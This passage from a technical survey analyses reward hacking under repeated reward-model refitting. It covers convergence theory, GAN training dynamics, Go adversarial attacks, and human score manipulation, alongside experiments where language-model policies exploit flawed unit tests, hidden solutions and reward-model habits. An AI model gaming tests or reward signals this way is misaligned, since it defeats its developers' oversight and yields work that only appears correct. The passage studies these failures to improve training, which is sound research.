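An apparent jump in proxy exploitation may come from testing too few model sizes. Beigi and colleagues call their result "threshold-like", but it is based on only three models. The hack rate rises by 18 percentage points per doubling of size between the first two models and by 17 between the last two. A straight line fits all three points to within a percentage point when the hack rate is plotted against the logarithm of model size.

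The choice of measure can also make steady growth look sudden. Suppose each training step multiplies an exploit's odds by 1.1, starting from one in a million. The exploit stays below 10 per cent of answers for about 122 steps and then reaches 90 per cent in another 46. Plotted in log-odds, the same growth is a straight line.

Strict definitions have a similar effect. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, solutions that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete tests became more common before outright hacks did. When questioned, the model could also explain how to exploit the tests about 60 steps before it regularly did so.

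These objections are weaker against Pan and colleagues. Commute time is a continuous measure with no cut-off, and stopping on the slip road is plainly different from merging. They also sampled more finely, since they have a set of 23 clearly good or bad policies for this task. A steep but continuous change could still lie between two neighbouring sizes.

This dispute has limited bearing on the convergence theorem, because a steep continuous response can push ρ above 1 just as a jump can. The theorem depends on how much the response changes per unit change in the *proxy*, which none of these experiments measures.

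### Ties and discoveries

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) separates adaptation to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, in which someone also revises the evaluator. The experiments above study adaptation to a fixed evaluator, varying the optimizer's strength c while keeping θ fixed. Sensitivity instead compares responses to different θ at the same c.

If an optimizer is choosing between two strategies it already knows, a sudden switch to exploitation as capability rises can reveal that small changes in the proxy would also cause a switch. Suppose an honest strategy always scores 1 and an exploit scores c + θ, where c is the optimizer's capability and θ is how much the proxy overrates the exploit. The score rises with c because stronger optimizers carry out the exploit better. At θ = 0.3, optimizers switch to the exploit when c passes 0.7. An optimizer at c =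 0.7 is at a tie, so a tiny change in θ can also change its choice. The same tie makes a strong optimizer sensitive to its proxy. An optimizer at c = 0.9 also exploits, but it would not switch back until θ fell to about 0.1.

A sudden onset of exploitation as capability c rises need not mean that the response to θ jumps, because weaker optimizers may not have found the exploit. Suppose the exploit scores 2 + θ for anyone who finds it, but only optimizers with c above 0.7 do. Exploitation again begins suddenly at 0.7, yet a small change in θ near 0.3 changes no optimizer's behavior. The response to θ can also jump without a sudden onset as capability rises. If every optimizer knows both strategies and switches at θ = 0, then all of them exploit in a test at θ = 0.5, and the test shows no jump with capability.

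The proxy score helps tell these cases apart. At a tie, both strategies score the same, so the score stays continuous when the optimizer switches. A discovery makes the score jump, from 1 to 2.3 in this example. Pan and colleagues report that the proxy reward rises rapidly at their transitions, which suggests discovery. Their test of finer control in traffic looks more like a near-tie, because true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

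Several experiments on language models also point to discovery:

- In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight standard models learned to exploit a flawed reward. After fine-tuning on data that included some exploits, all the models tested learned to do so within 100 steps.
- In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models playing a word game with a hidden copy of the solution often needed several games to start using it, and then almost always used it again.
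- Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that sampling more answers per problem can bring hacking forward. They suggest that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack, which training then reinforces.

Discovery also makes the response partly random. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which half of the sampled answers were hacks. When they used five runs to predict the median onset in five other runs of the same recipe, the average error was 24 per cent. The average response over many runs could therefore change smoothly with θ even if each run switches abruptly. But a developer who trains one policy per round gets data from only one run, which the smooth average does not describe.

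Measuring sensitivity would require training the same optimizer against slightly different proxies. Beigi and colleagues come closest to this. They took a model that was already hacking in about 40 per cent of its answers and continued training copies of it with different loopholes closed. When only one loophole was left open, the copy shifted to it, and after 60 steps that loophole accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of its hacks. This shows that the policy closely follows changes in the proxy. But closing a loophole is a large change, so the result does not measure how strongly the policy responds to small ones.

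### When the optimizer improves between refits

The experiments more directly show a separate problem. The convergence theorem assumes that the response map D(θ) stays the same throughout the loop. If the optimizer becomes stronger between refits, the same proxy leads to different data, so the map has changed.

A stable proxy can then fail without changing. In the tie example with θ = 0.2, an optimizer with c = 0.7 would score 0.9 from the exploit, so it stays honest. If the optimizer improves to c = 0.9, the exploit would score 1.1, so it switches to the exploit.

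In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), whether a proxy is hackable similarly depends on what the optimizer can do. A proxy is hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In one example, a robot's cleaning of the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. If the robot can clean only one room, the proxy is not hackable, because it never ranks a worse room above a better one. If the robot can clean two, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 on the proxy but is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 but is worth 3.

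Beigi and colleagues found that a model's response to the same proxy changed after earlier exposure to it. They took a model that had already learned to hack and trained it on the complete tests for 80 steps, and hacking fell to 3 per cent. When they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who trained for 100 steps per round would therefore see little hacking on the first exposure and a great deal on the second. Restarting each round from the original checkpoint would remove this effect, but moving to a stronger base model would still change the response map.

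Gao and colleagues' estimate of the benefit of refitting also depends on the optimizer staying the same. If k rounds of refitting divide the distance d equally, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts B·d·log k more true reward than a single round. This assumes that the coefficients A and B are the same in every round, but they could change if the optimizer became better at finding the proxy's flaws. Gao and colleagues leave testing this assumption to future work.

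A loop can appear to converge before it fails. In the earlier example with one exploit, refitting converges only if τ is at least 0.25. Suppose τ starts at 0.5 and the exploit's lead at 1, and the optimizer strengthens so that τ falls by 10 per cent each round. The lead alternates in sign but shrinks to about 0.04 in size after seven rounds. By then τ has dropped below 0.25, and the swings begin to grow. After 16 rounds the lead is back at 0.85, and the policy alternates between using the exploit in nearly every answer and in almost none. The bounds on tracking a drifting stable point don't apply here, because they require ρ to stay below 1, and in this loop ρ rises above 1 while the stable point stays fixed.

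## Cycling in generative adversarial networks and learning in games

In the experiments above, the optimizer learned while the proxy stayed fixed. In some machine learning systems both sides learn, and their behavior offers an analogy for a refitting loop. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a *generator*, which produces samples such as images, with a *discriminator*, which learns to tell those samples from real data. The generator trains to raise the score the discriminator gives its samples, while the discriminator trains to lower the score of the generator's current samples.

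The discriminator corresponds to the proxy and the generator to the optimizer. The analogy is loose, so GANs can show what may happen when two learners keep adapting to each other, but not how a particular reward model will behave.

### The game with payoff xy

One player chooses x to minimize the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither gains by moving alone. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel, so x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η².

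With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005, so the distance grows 145-fold in 1,000 steps. The players spiral outwards, completing a turn about every 63 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not stop it. At η = 0.01, each turn still adds 3 per cent to the distance, compared with 37 per cent at η = 0.1.

The order of updates also matters. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) show in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that if y's update uses the new value of x, the path stays bounded but never settles, and the average position approaches the equilibrium.

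The payoff in this game is smooth and both players move gradually, so a loop's failure to settle is not in itself evidence of infinite sensitivity. The game lacks curvature because its payoff, xy, is linear in each player's own variable. The loss βzθ, which made refitting flip between 1 and −1 at any positive sensitivity, has the same form.

### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in a minimal GAN. All the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its samples at one point g, and the discriminator's score is a straight line with slope s. While g is away from 0, the slope pushes it back towards 0 and keeps getting steeper. The slope is steepest when g reaches 0, so g overshoots to the other side.

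With infinitely small steps, g² + s² stays constant, so the generator's position g and the discriminator's slope s move in a circle. Simultaneous steps make them spiral outwards, and alternating steps cycled with no sign of convergence. Starting the generator exactly on the data doesn't help, because nothing then pushes the slope to zero.

A penalty of cs²/2 on the discriminator fixes this. For any positive c, training that starts near the equilibrium converges to it if the steps are small enough. For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues penalize the squared gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to its input, on either real data (R1) or generated data (R2), and prove local convergence for both. In the two-parameter case, either penalty reduces to quadratic regularization, the remedy from the first section.

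Gradient steps need much less curvature to converge than full refitting does. In the xy game, each simultaneous step of size η multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². Adding a penalty of cy²/2, with c below 2, lowers the long-run factor to 1 + η² − ηc, so the steps converge if c is greater than η. If x also has a penalty, kx²/2, and the players take turns moving to their best responses, the best y is x/c and the best x is −y/k, so each full round multiplies x by −1/(kc). With k = c = ½, that factor is −4, and the players move further from equilibrium every round. With the same penalties, simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 bring them about 4.5 per cent closer each time.

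### Smooth learners that never settle

Regularized learners can also cycle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players who keep a running total of what each option would have earned and play the mix of options that maximizes this total minus a convex penalty, the regularizer. An entropy penalty gives the exponential response formula with running totals in place of scores. These players are no-regret learners, and in continuous time their average regret falls in proportion to 1/t whatever the opponent does.

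Suppose two such learners play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the game has an equilibrium that gives every option a positive probability. From almost every starting point, play then returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often, while its average over time approaches equilibrium. Play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it.

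The proof follows a set of starting points in the space of running totals, measured relative to one benchmark option per player. Each player's totals grow at a rate that depends only on the opponent's current mix, so the set keeps its volume as it moves and can't shrink to a point. A second quantity, which resembles a distance from equilibrium, stays constant and prevents the set from escaping to infinity. By a theorem of Poincaré, motion that preserves volume and stays bounded must keep returning close to where it started.

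Regularization makes these players' responses continuous, but it doesn't limit how far the totals can grow, just as a trust region doesn't limit how far a policy can drift when it trains against one reward model after another. But a KL penalty towards a fixed reference keeps pulling the policy back, like the term kx²/2 above, and this damps the cycle. The averages that converge correspond to the stable mixtures of an earlier section.

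*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) analyses multiplicative weights, the version of the entropy-regularized learner that updates in finite steps. In zero-sum games, these finite steps make the volume of a cloud of starting points grow exponentially. In rock-paper-scissors, some starting points arbitrarily close to the even mix lead to long stretches in which each player plays one option almost all the time.

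### Why looking ahead helps

A plain gradient step in the xy game moves along the tangent to a circle around the equilibrium, so it always ends farther from the equilibrium. A step that used the gradient at its destination would be the reverse of such a step, so it would move inwards and divide the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + η². Taking this step exactly requires solving for both players' next positions at once.

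*Extragradient* updates approximate it. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, returns to the starting position and takes the real step with the new gradient. In the xy game, each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by a factor of about 145 over 1,000 updates, about the same factor by which plain gradient steps increase it.

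*Optimistic* updates avoid the trial step by adding the gradient's change since the previous step to the current gradient, as a forecast of where the opponent is heading. The distance then shrinks about 160-fold. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) proves that both methods converge by treating them as approximations of the destination-gradient step.

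These fixes depend on the players having opposed interests. Cheung and Piliouras prove that in coordination games, where both players want the same outcomes, the optimistic version of multiplicative weights expands volume exponentially and the plain version contracts it, the reverse of what happens when interests are opposed.

Forecasting can also backfire when each side responds in full. In the earlier example, where the data have mean 1 − 1.5θ, suppose the designer fits to a forecast equal to twice the latest mean minus the previous one. In the long run this multiplies the error by about −3.4 per round instead of −1.5, because the errors alternate in sign and the latest trend points the wrong way. Fitting to the average of the last two means instead makes the swings die out.

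### How stable GAN training has become

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a modern baseline called R3GAN, which scores each generated image relative to a real one and applies both R1 and R2. The paper proves that either penalty is enough for convergence near the equilibrium. But in a test on images of 1,000 types, training with R1 alone diverged early, and varying the penalty's strength between 0.1 and 100 didn't help. With both penalties, training was stable and the generator produced all 1,000 types.

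Huang and colleagues explain that training starts far from the equilibrium, where penalizing the discriminator on real data does little to control it on generated data. A reward model has a similar problem if its developer regularizes it only on answers that the policy no longer gives.

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) found in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* that naively scaling up GANs made training less stable. But their models trained reliably from the smallest size to the largest when they added supervision inside the generator and adjusted learning rates to network width.

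Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, trained a text-to-image generator with an adversarial loss alone. A plain Transformer discriminator collapsed, so they limited how sharply its output could vary with its input. Training went well at first but later oscillated and slowly deteriorated. The discriminator received each image as a fixed random mixture of features, and both networks had adapted to that particular mixture. The average gap between the discriminator's scores for real and generated images was about 5 under the original mixture and about 0 under a new one.

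This gap stayed large and almost constant while image quality fell, so the discriminator's scores did not reveal the decline. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps kept training much steadier. Li and colleagues still regard the balance between the two networks as unsettled. Stable training is now possible at large scale, but it relies on deliberate limits on the discriminator.

### What carries over to a refitted proxy

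GAN training resembles repeated refitting in that both have two adaptive sides and a strong responder, and both can fail when the fitted side's loss lacks curvature. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a GAN from the usual parts of RLHF, training a language model to imitate GPT-5-Chat with a discriminator as its reward model. When they froze the discriminator, the language model began exploiting it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, but they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps when they kept updating it.

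That result favours frequent updates over a frozen proxy, but a GAN discriminator, unlike a reward model, learns to classify answers by origin rather than quality. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the discriminator's ideal score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability of giving it to the student's, plus a constant.

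Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. If the student does the reverse, the ideal discriminator scores A above B by 2.77. If the student matches the teacher, the two score equally, and if the student gives A 95 per cent of the time, B scores higher by 1.56. A human who prefers A to B four times out of five does so whatever the policy writes, so the ideal reward model always scores A above B by 1.39. Correct labels therefore remove the GAN's main source of cycling, a target that reverses when the generator overshoots.

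This anchor holds only where the data contain the relevant answers. In the earlier example with one exploit, correct labels add no curvature once the policy drops the exploit. The proxy then loses what it learned about the exploit, so cycling remains possible.

Ma and colleagues addressed this directly by replacing half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the previous 16 steps, which adds curvature whenever those comparisons have some. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance once, compared with six times without the old comparisons. The resulting models also scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, usually by 1 or 2 percentage points. A reward model should gain at least as much from old comparisons, because its old labels stay correct, whereas a discriminator's old comparisons describe an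 earlier version of the student.

The developer and the policy are also only partly opposed. If a reward model raises its score for good answers, the policy gives more of them and correct labels confirm the score. A higher score leads to data that lower it, as in the xy game, only when the answers are exploits. This suggests that any cycling would be confined to exploits, and it is a reason not to adopt optimistic updates based on results for zero-sum games. Adversarial retraining of game-playing systems is closer to the zero-sum case, since the attacker's win is the system's loss.

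Repeated refitting seems less likely to converge than GAN training because its updates are larger. GAN training usually alternates small updates, and practitioners tune the ratio of generator to discriminator updates. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), for instance, starts with one discriminator update for every five policy updates. RLHF often trains the policy at length against each reward model and then refits that model in full, which is closer to the best responses that diverged above than to the small steps that converged.

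Training can converge even when one player's best response jumps, provided the other player moves slowly. In a variant of the two-parameter GAN that limits the discriminator's slope to between −1 and 1, the best slope switches from one limit to the other as the generator crosses the data. Mescheder and colleagues note that training converges if the discriminator is always fully trained, but generally not if there is a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. With a fully trained discriminator, the generator moves toward the data and, with steps of fixed size, ends up within about one step of them. With a refitted proxy, the policy jumps instead, so the reward model would have to move slowly.

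## Experiments that refit a reward model against its own optimizer

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of the full RLHF loop, training a policy at length against each new reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, replaced the human labellers and also measured true quality, so the labels were correct by construction.

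Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, and most configurations ran with eight random seeds. At that coefficient, a KL divergence of 200 subtracts only 0.02 points from the policy's score, so the length of training limited the policy far more than the penalty did.

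### Four rounds with a small policy

The best configuration trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the same supervised checkpoint every time. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round, though the gains flattened after about three rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that divergence under every method of combining the data. Some overoptimization remained in every configuration.

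Pooling the data may have worked best because averaging over rounds damps overshooting, as theory predicts, or because a pooled dataset is four times as large by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues included a variant that drew equally from all rounds while keeping the total size fixed. It did only slightly better than using the newest comparisons alone, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the extra labels.

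Combining the reward models helped less than pooling the data. Averaging the scores or the weights of successive 70-million-parameter models did no better than using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores did almost as well as pooling the data.

Policies that continued from the previous round's weights did worst. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the answers had become so uniform that training had little left to select from. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final weights produced steady improvement but did not recover the seeds that had overoptimized badly. These failures come from the optimizer, so a more accurate reward model would not necessarily fix them. *Qwen-CUA* (2026),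 which describes training an agent to operate computers, gives a similar reason for starting every supervised run from the same checkpoint.

### What the results imply about ε and ρ

Wolf and colleagues measured neither the sensitivity nor the contraction ratio. The reward models' parameters cannot be used to check for convergence either, because every refit started with a new random output layer, so two refits on identical data would have ended with different weights. The narrowing gap shows that the reward models became more accurate on the answers they led the optimizer to produce, which could happen with ρ above or below 1.

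One configuration, run with four seeds, comes close to the theorem's loop because it used only the newest comparisons and restarted the policy each time. The gap narrowed there too, though more slowly than with pooled data. Steady improvement over three rounds is evidence against a simple cycle like the one in the earlier one-exploit example, but the average score could still have risen smoothly if many exploits came and went at different times.

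Four rounds are also too few to reveal slow divergence. If each refit multiplied an error by −1.1, three refits would enlarge it by only a third, and the general improvement from extra labels could easily hide that growth. A policy of 410 million parameters may also miss exploits that a larger one would find. Wolf and colleagues defend the size by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size hardly affected overoptimization but tested only two sizes in a single round.

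The small KL coefficient makes the result more surprising. If training had reached the exact optimum of the penalized objective, the steepest slope between two answers would have been 1/(4τ), or 2,500 per point of score. The loop still improved, so either training stopped well short of that optimum, or the loop spent little time near ties, or both.

### Reward models that change during training

Other experiments update the reward model while the policy trains rather than after each round. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on mathematics problems, using a reward model that judged answers against a reference solution. With the reward model fixed, the larger policy (1.5 billion parameters) collapsed around step 120. Its reward rose nearly to the maximum, but its average accuracy fell from 54.9 per cent before training to 38.9 per cent at the end.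 When they updated the reward model at every step, accuracy reached 58.0 per cent.

The reward model also stayed stable. Its accuracy on a fixed test remained near 89.7 per cent, varying by less than half a point. Hong and colleagues refitted it on correct solutions from the policy, confirmed by a rule-based checker, and on incorrect ones from another language model, which rewrote correct solutions to end in a wrong answer. They did not use the policy's own mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that updating the reward model can prevent a collapse, but not that training on labelled exploits corrects the reward model. Training on the checker alone gave 57.5 per cent, almost as much.

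Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separate the effect of refitting from that of new labels. They keep the original comparisons and weight each one by the probability that the current policy would produce both answers, divided by the probability that the starting policy would. Retraining on the weighted data approximates refitting on the current policy's answers. The method beat standard RLHF on a summarization task and a chatbot task, so refitting can help without new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports faster training and better generalization from adapting a reward model to the current policy's answers.

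Weighting cannot correct an exploit that is missing from the original comparisons, and it is unreliable when the exploit is rare in them. If training makes an exploit 1,000 times as common, a comparison between two answers that both use it gets a weight of a million, and a few such comparisons can dominate the fit.

Frequent refitting does not always prevent collapse. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator and refitted a small scoring network before every generator step. The network learned to rank good real videos above both generated videos and poor real ones, which makes it partly a GAN discriminator. The generator improved at first, and a measure of motion rose from 68 to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate. That measure then fell below 20 as the generator began producing almost static videos.

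The remedy in *CoRe* restrains the generator. It gets no extra reward for scoring above a matching real video, and a further term pulls the generated video's features towards those of the real one. With these anchors, the motion score was 87 at step 600. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because many of those steps updated only the scoring network. The described training schedule implies that the generator had received at most 300 updates by then. The unanchored run with the same learning rate still scored 78 after 200 updates and had collapsed by 550.

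### Comparisons that carry no information about an exploit

Pairwise labels provide little evidence about an exploit once nearly all answers use it, a difficulty that the earlier example with one exploit left out. If a share p of the policy's answers use the exploit, and a developer compares two random answers to the same prompt, a share 2p(1 − p) of the comparisons pair an exploit with an ordinary answer. That is half of them at p = 0.5 but about 2 per cent at p = 0.99. At p = 1 there are none, so even if every label is correct, the labels give the reward model no evidence about whether the exploit is bad.

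*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a refitting loop that began with comparisons favouring answers with a certain bias. The first optimized policies showed that bias in nearly all their answers. The experimenters then sampled four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the results to the old data and trained again from the initial policy. Over several rounds the bias became less common, but the policy's gains in quality also shrank. Both answers were biased in most of the new comparisons, so these comparisons mainly diluted the old evidence in favour of the bias and supplied little evidence against it.

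A developer can avoid this by pairing the new policy's answers with answers that lack the exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did so with a far larger policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reply to patients in counselling conversations. When they trained it against a fixed reward model, its score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39, while its reward kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent.

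They had already used a language model to identify 20 such habits. For the refit, they built about 15,000 comparisons in which the preferred reply showed none of the habits and the rejected reply showed at least one, and added them to the original 30,000. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then declined, and the habits that emerged were mostly different.

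This experiment comes closest of these to testing sensitivity, because only the reward model changed and the optimizer stayed the same. The two reward models had almost equal accuracy on a test set, 78.48 and 78.61 per cent, but two models with those accuracies could disagree on anything from 0.1 to 43 per cent of the test comparisons. A third of the training data was new and targeted the exploits the policy used most, so any successful correction would produce a large change in behaviour.

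The result from Baldo and colleagues does not contradict that of Wolf and colleagues either, since both groups found overoptimization after one refit. But it shows that a strong policy can switch to a second set of exploits when the first no longer earns high reward. Nobody knows how many such sets there are, because Baldo and colleagues refitted only once.

The main method updates the proxy faster. Every five steps, a language model looks for a new habit and can add one penalty for it. A penalty lapses once no sampled reply triggers it. With this method, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. The most common habits persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed in force. Rarer habits vanished and their penalties lapsed, so those habits could return and go unpenalized until the language model added a new penalty.

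### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Go programs provide a longer loop. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, plays far better than any human, yet attackers can beat it with a strategy that loses to amateurs. In the best-known version, KataGo builds a ring of stones, misjudges the ring's safety and loses it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained KataGo against such an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Here KataGo is the proxy and the attacker is the optimizer. The rules determine who won, so the labels are again correct.

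Each new version of the program soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it trained on, given a moderate amount of search. It also beat the earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker won 42 per cent of its games against the final program, even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the program, won 81 per cent of its games when the program examined 512 positions per move. Retraining made attacks harder, since the same attacker won only 4 per cent when the program examined 4,096 positions.

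KataGo's developer ran a slower version of this loop. In December 2022, the developer began starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions typical of the ring attack, and in February 2024 added positions from two newer attacks. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network when that network searched 65,536 positions per move. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer and still beat it 78 per cent of the time, so the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks.

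The loop failed because the attackers kept finding new variants, nearly all of them ring attacks that differed in the size and position of the ring or in the stones inside it. To human players, the variants look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. The program still defeated old attacks, and its training data included games from every earlier round, so the loop did not cycle.

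Go is therefore poor evidence that capable optimizers jump. The attackers seem to have moved only a short distance, into positions where the program's training did not carry over. In the theorem's terms, this suggests a large β (the loss changes sharply with the data) but not necessarily a large ε. Nobody has measured either constant for Go.

### Why the two kinds of loop ended differently

The results differ partly because the tests did. Wolf and colleagues measured average quality along an ordinary training run, whereas Tseng and colleagues asked whether any attacker within their budget could win. The Go loop also made progress by Wolf's standard, because each program beat every attacker it had been trained against. The reward models would have failed Tseng's test, since some overoptimization remained after all four rounds.

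The optimizers also differed in how much they were trained. In Go, the attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defence, and each attacker trained until it won most of its games or used up its budget. The language model trained for a fixed 6,000 steps, and in the best configuration it restarted from the same point every round.

Their incentives differed too. Go is a zero-sum game, whereas a policy can also earn reward by giving good answers, and those answers earn a larger share of the reward as the reward model improves. This is probably the most important of the three differences, because a reward model with exploits can still be useful if they are harder to find than good answers. A more capable policy weakens that protection if it improves faster at finding exploits than at the task.

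A small experiment would bring the two kinds of evidence together by freezing the final reward model and training a new, stronger policy against it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early version in Atari games. The experimenters froze the reward model from their best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent learned to exploit the reward model, and its game score fell sharply while its predicted reward rose. A reward model can therefore work well for one agent throughout training and fail with the next. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn of the same danger when evaluator and policy adapt to each other, since the pair can settle on a shared blind spot instead of removing it.

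### An experiment that would measure sensitivity

None of these experiments compared an optimizer's responses to two nearly identical reward models. The set-up used by Wolf and colleagues could do this with few changes:

1. Fit two reward models to the same comparisons, except that a small share, say 1 per cent, differ between them. Use the same random output layer for both.
2. Measure how far apart the models are by their predictions on a broad, fixed set of answer pairs.
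3. Train policies against each model from the same checkpoint, with several seeds and at several KL coefficients.
4. Compare the resulting policies, then collect comparisons from each and refit.

In step 4, the distance between the policies divided by the distance between the reward models estimates the sensitivity near that point. Repeating the test with half as many altered comparisons would help distinguish a steep response from a jump. If the response is steep, the policies should end up closer together as the reward models do, whereas at a jump they would stay just as far apart.

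After strong optimization, even two runs against the same reward model may share almost no exact answers. Total variation distance would then be close to 1 regardless of how much the reward models differed. Coarser measures, such as the frequency of each known exploit or the gold score, would be more informative.

The second result is more direct evidence about convergence. If the two refitted reward models are closer together than the original pair, the loop contracted in that round, and showing this doesn't require knowing ε, β or γ separately. If the models' disagreements reverse sign after a round, the loop is overshooting and damping should help. Damping will not help if the disagreements keep their sign and grow.

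Random variation between runs could inflate the estimated ratio unless the experimenters measure it and subtract it. Suppose the original reward models have a root-mean-square difference of 0.10 and the refitted ones also differ by 0.10, for an apparent ratio of 1. If repeated runs from a single reward model produce refits that differ by 0.08, and the noise is independent, the part due to the original difference is √(0.10² − 0.08²) = 0.06. The ratio is then 0.6, so the loop is contracting.

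The experiment is feasible at this scale. Wolf and colleagues report about 35 hours on one A100 GPU for four rounds with one seed. At that rate, testing two reward models with five KL coefficients and eight seeds would take 80 single rounds, or about 700 hours, plus the time for gold labels. The result would hold only near the reward models tested, but it would be more useful than the worst-case ε for predicting whether a particular loop will converge, provided that the experimenters repeat the test at several points along the loop and with policies of more than one size.

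## Human responses to deployed scoring rules and the estimation of sensitivity

Banks, schools and websites have scored people for decades, so field data can show whether people respond to a rule as sharply as the theory of exact best responses predicts. If they do, scores should pile up at any cutoff that matters and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this pattern in three published datasets and found it in only one.

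### Scores near a cutoff

In US credit data from 2003, scores ran from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly required 620 for a prime-rate loan. The distribution of scores shows no break at 620. This is modest evidence, since some lenders used other cutoffs or looked at more than the score.

The review site Yelp rounds each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, so a tiny rise in the average can raise the displayed rating by half a star. Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, found that an extra half star makes restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* estimates that a full star adds 5 to 9 per cent to revenue. Despite this incentive for owners to post fake reviews, there was no significant excess of restaurants just above the rounding thresholds.

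New York's high-school exit exams are the exception. Schools graded their own students' papers, and teachers could adjust a mark during grading. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) estimate in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that teachers inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near the cutoffs. In the journal version, they estimate that inflating a student's score raised the student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. Reforms then removed teachers' opportunity to adjust marks, and the bunching of scores at the cutoffs disappeared.

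Students wanted to pass before and after the reforms, but only the teachers could set a mark exactly. The smooth distributions of credit scores and restaurant ratings may likewise reflect weak control over the score rather than a lack of interest in it. The comparison between teachers and students is imperfect because their motives also differ. A language model in training determines every word of its answer and receives an exact score for it, so it resembles the teachers more than the students.

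Bunching at a pass mark is evidence that people can control scores, but not that sensitivity is high. Suppose that 1 per cent of students earn each mark, the pass mark is 65, and teachers lift to 65 40 per cent of the students who fall one to five marks short. The share of students on 65 then triples, from 1 to 3 per cent. If the pass mark rises to 66, 0.4 per cent of students are no longer lifted and drop five marks, while 2 per cent move up one. Across all students, the one-mark rise moves scores by an average of 0.04 marks, so the sensitivity is only 0.04.

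### Paying people to game a formula

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) directly tested how people respond to scoring rules. They built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones and paid them according to various rules. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whose phone use looked like a high earner's. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula, which rewarded outgoing calls and penalized outgoing texts.

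Participants who saw only the offer made 6.6 fewer calls and sent 14.4 more texts on average, both in the wrong direction. Those who saw the formula made 11.8 more calls and sent 15.7 fewer texts. The standard errors for the formula group's changes were 9.1 and 15.0, so the data are also compatible with no response.

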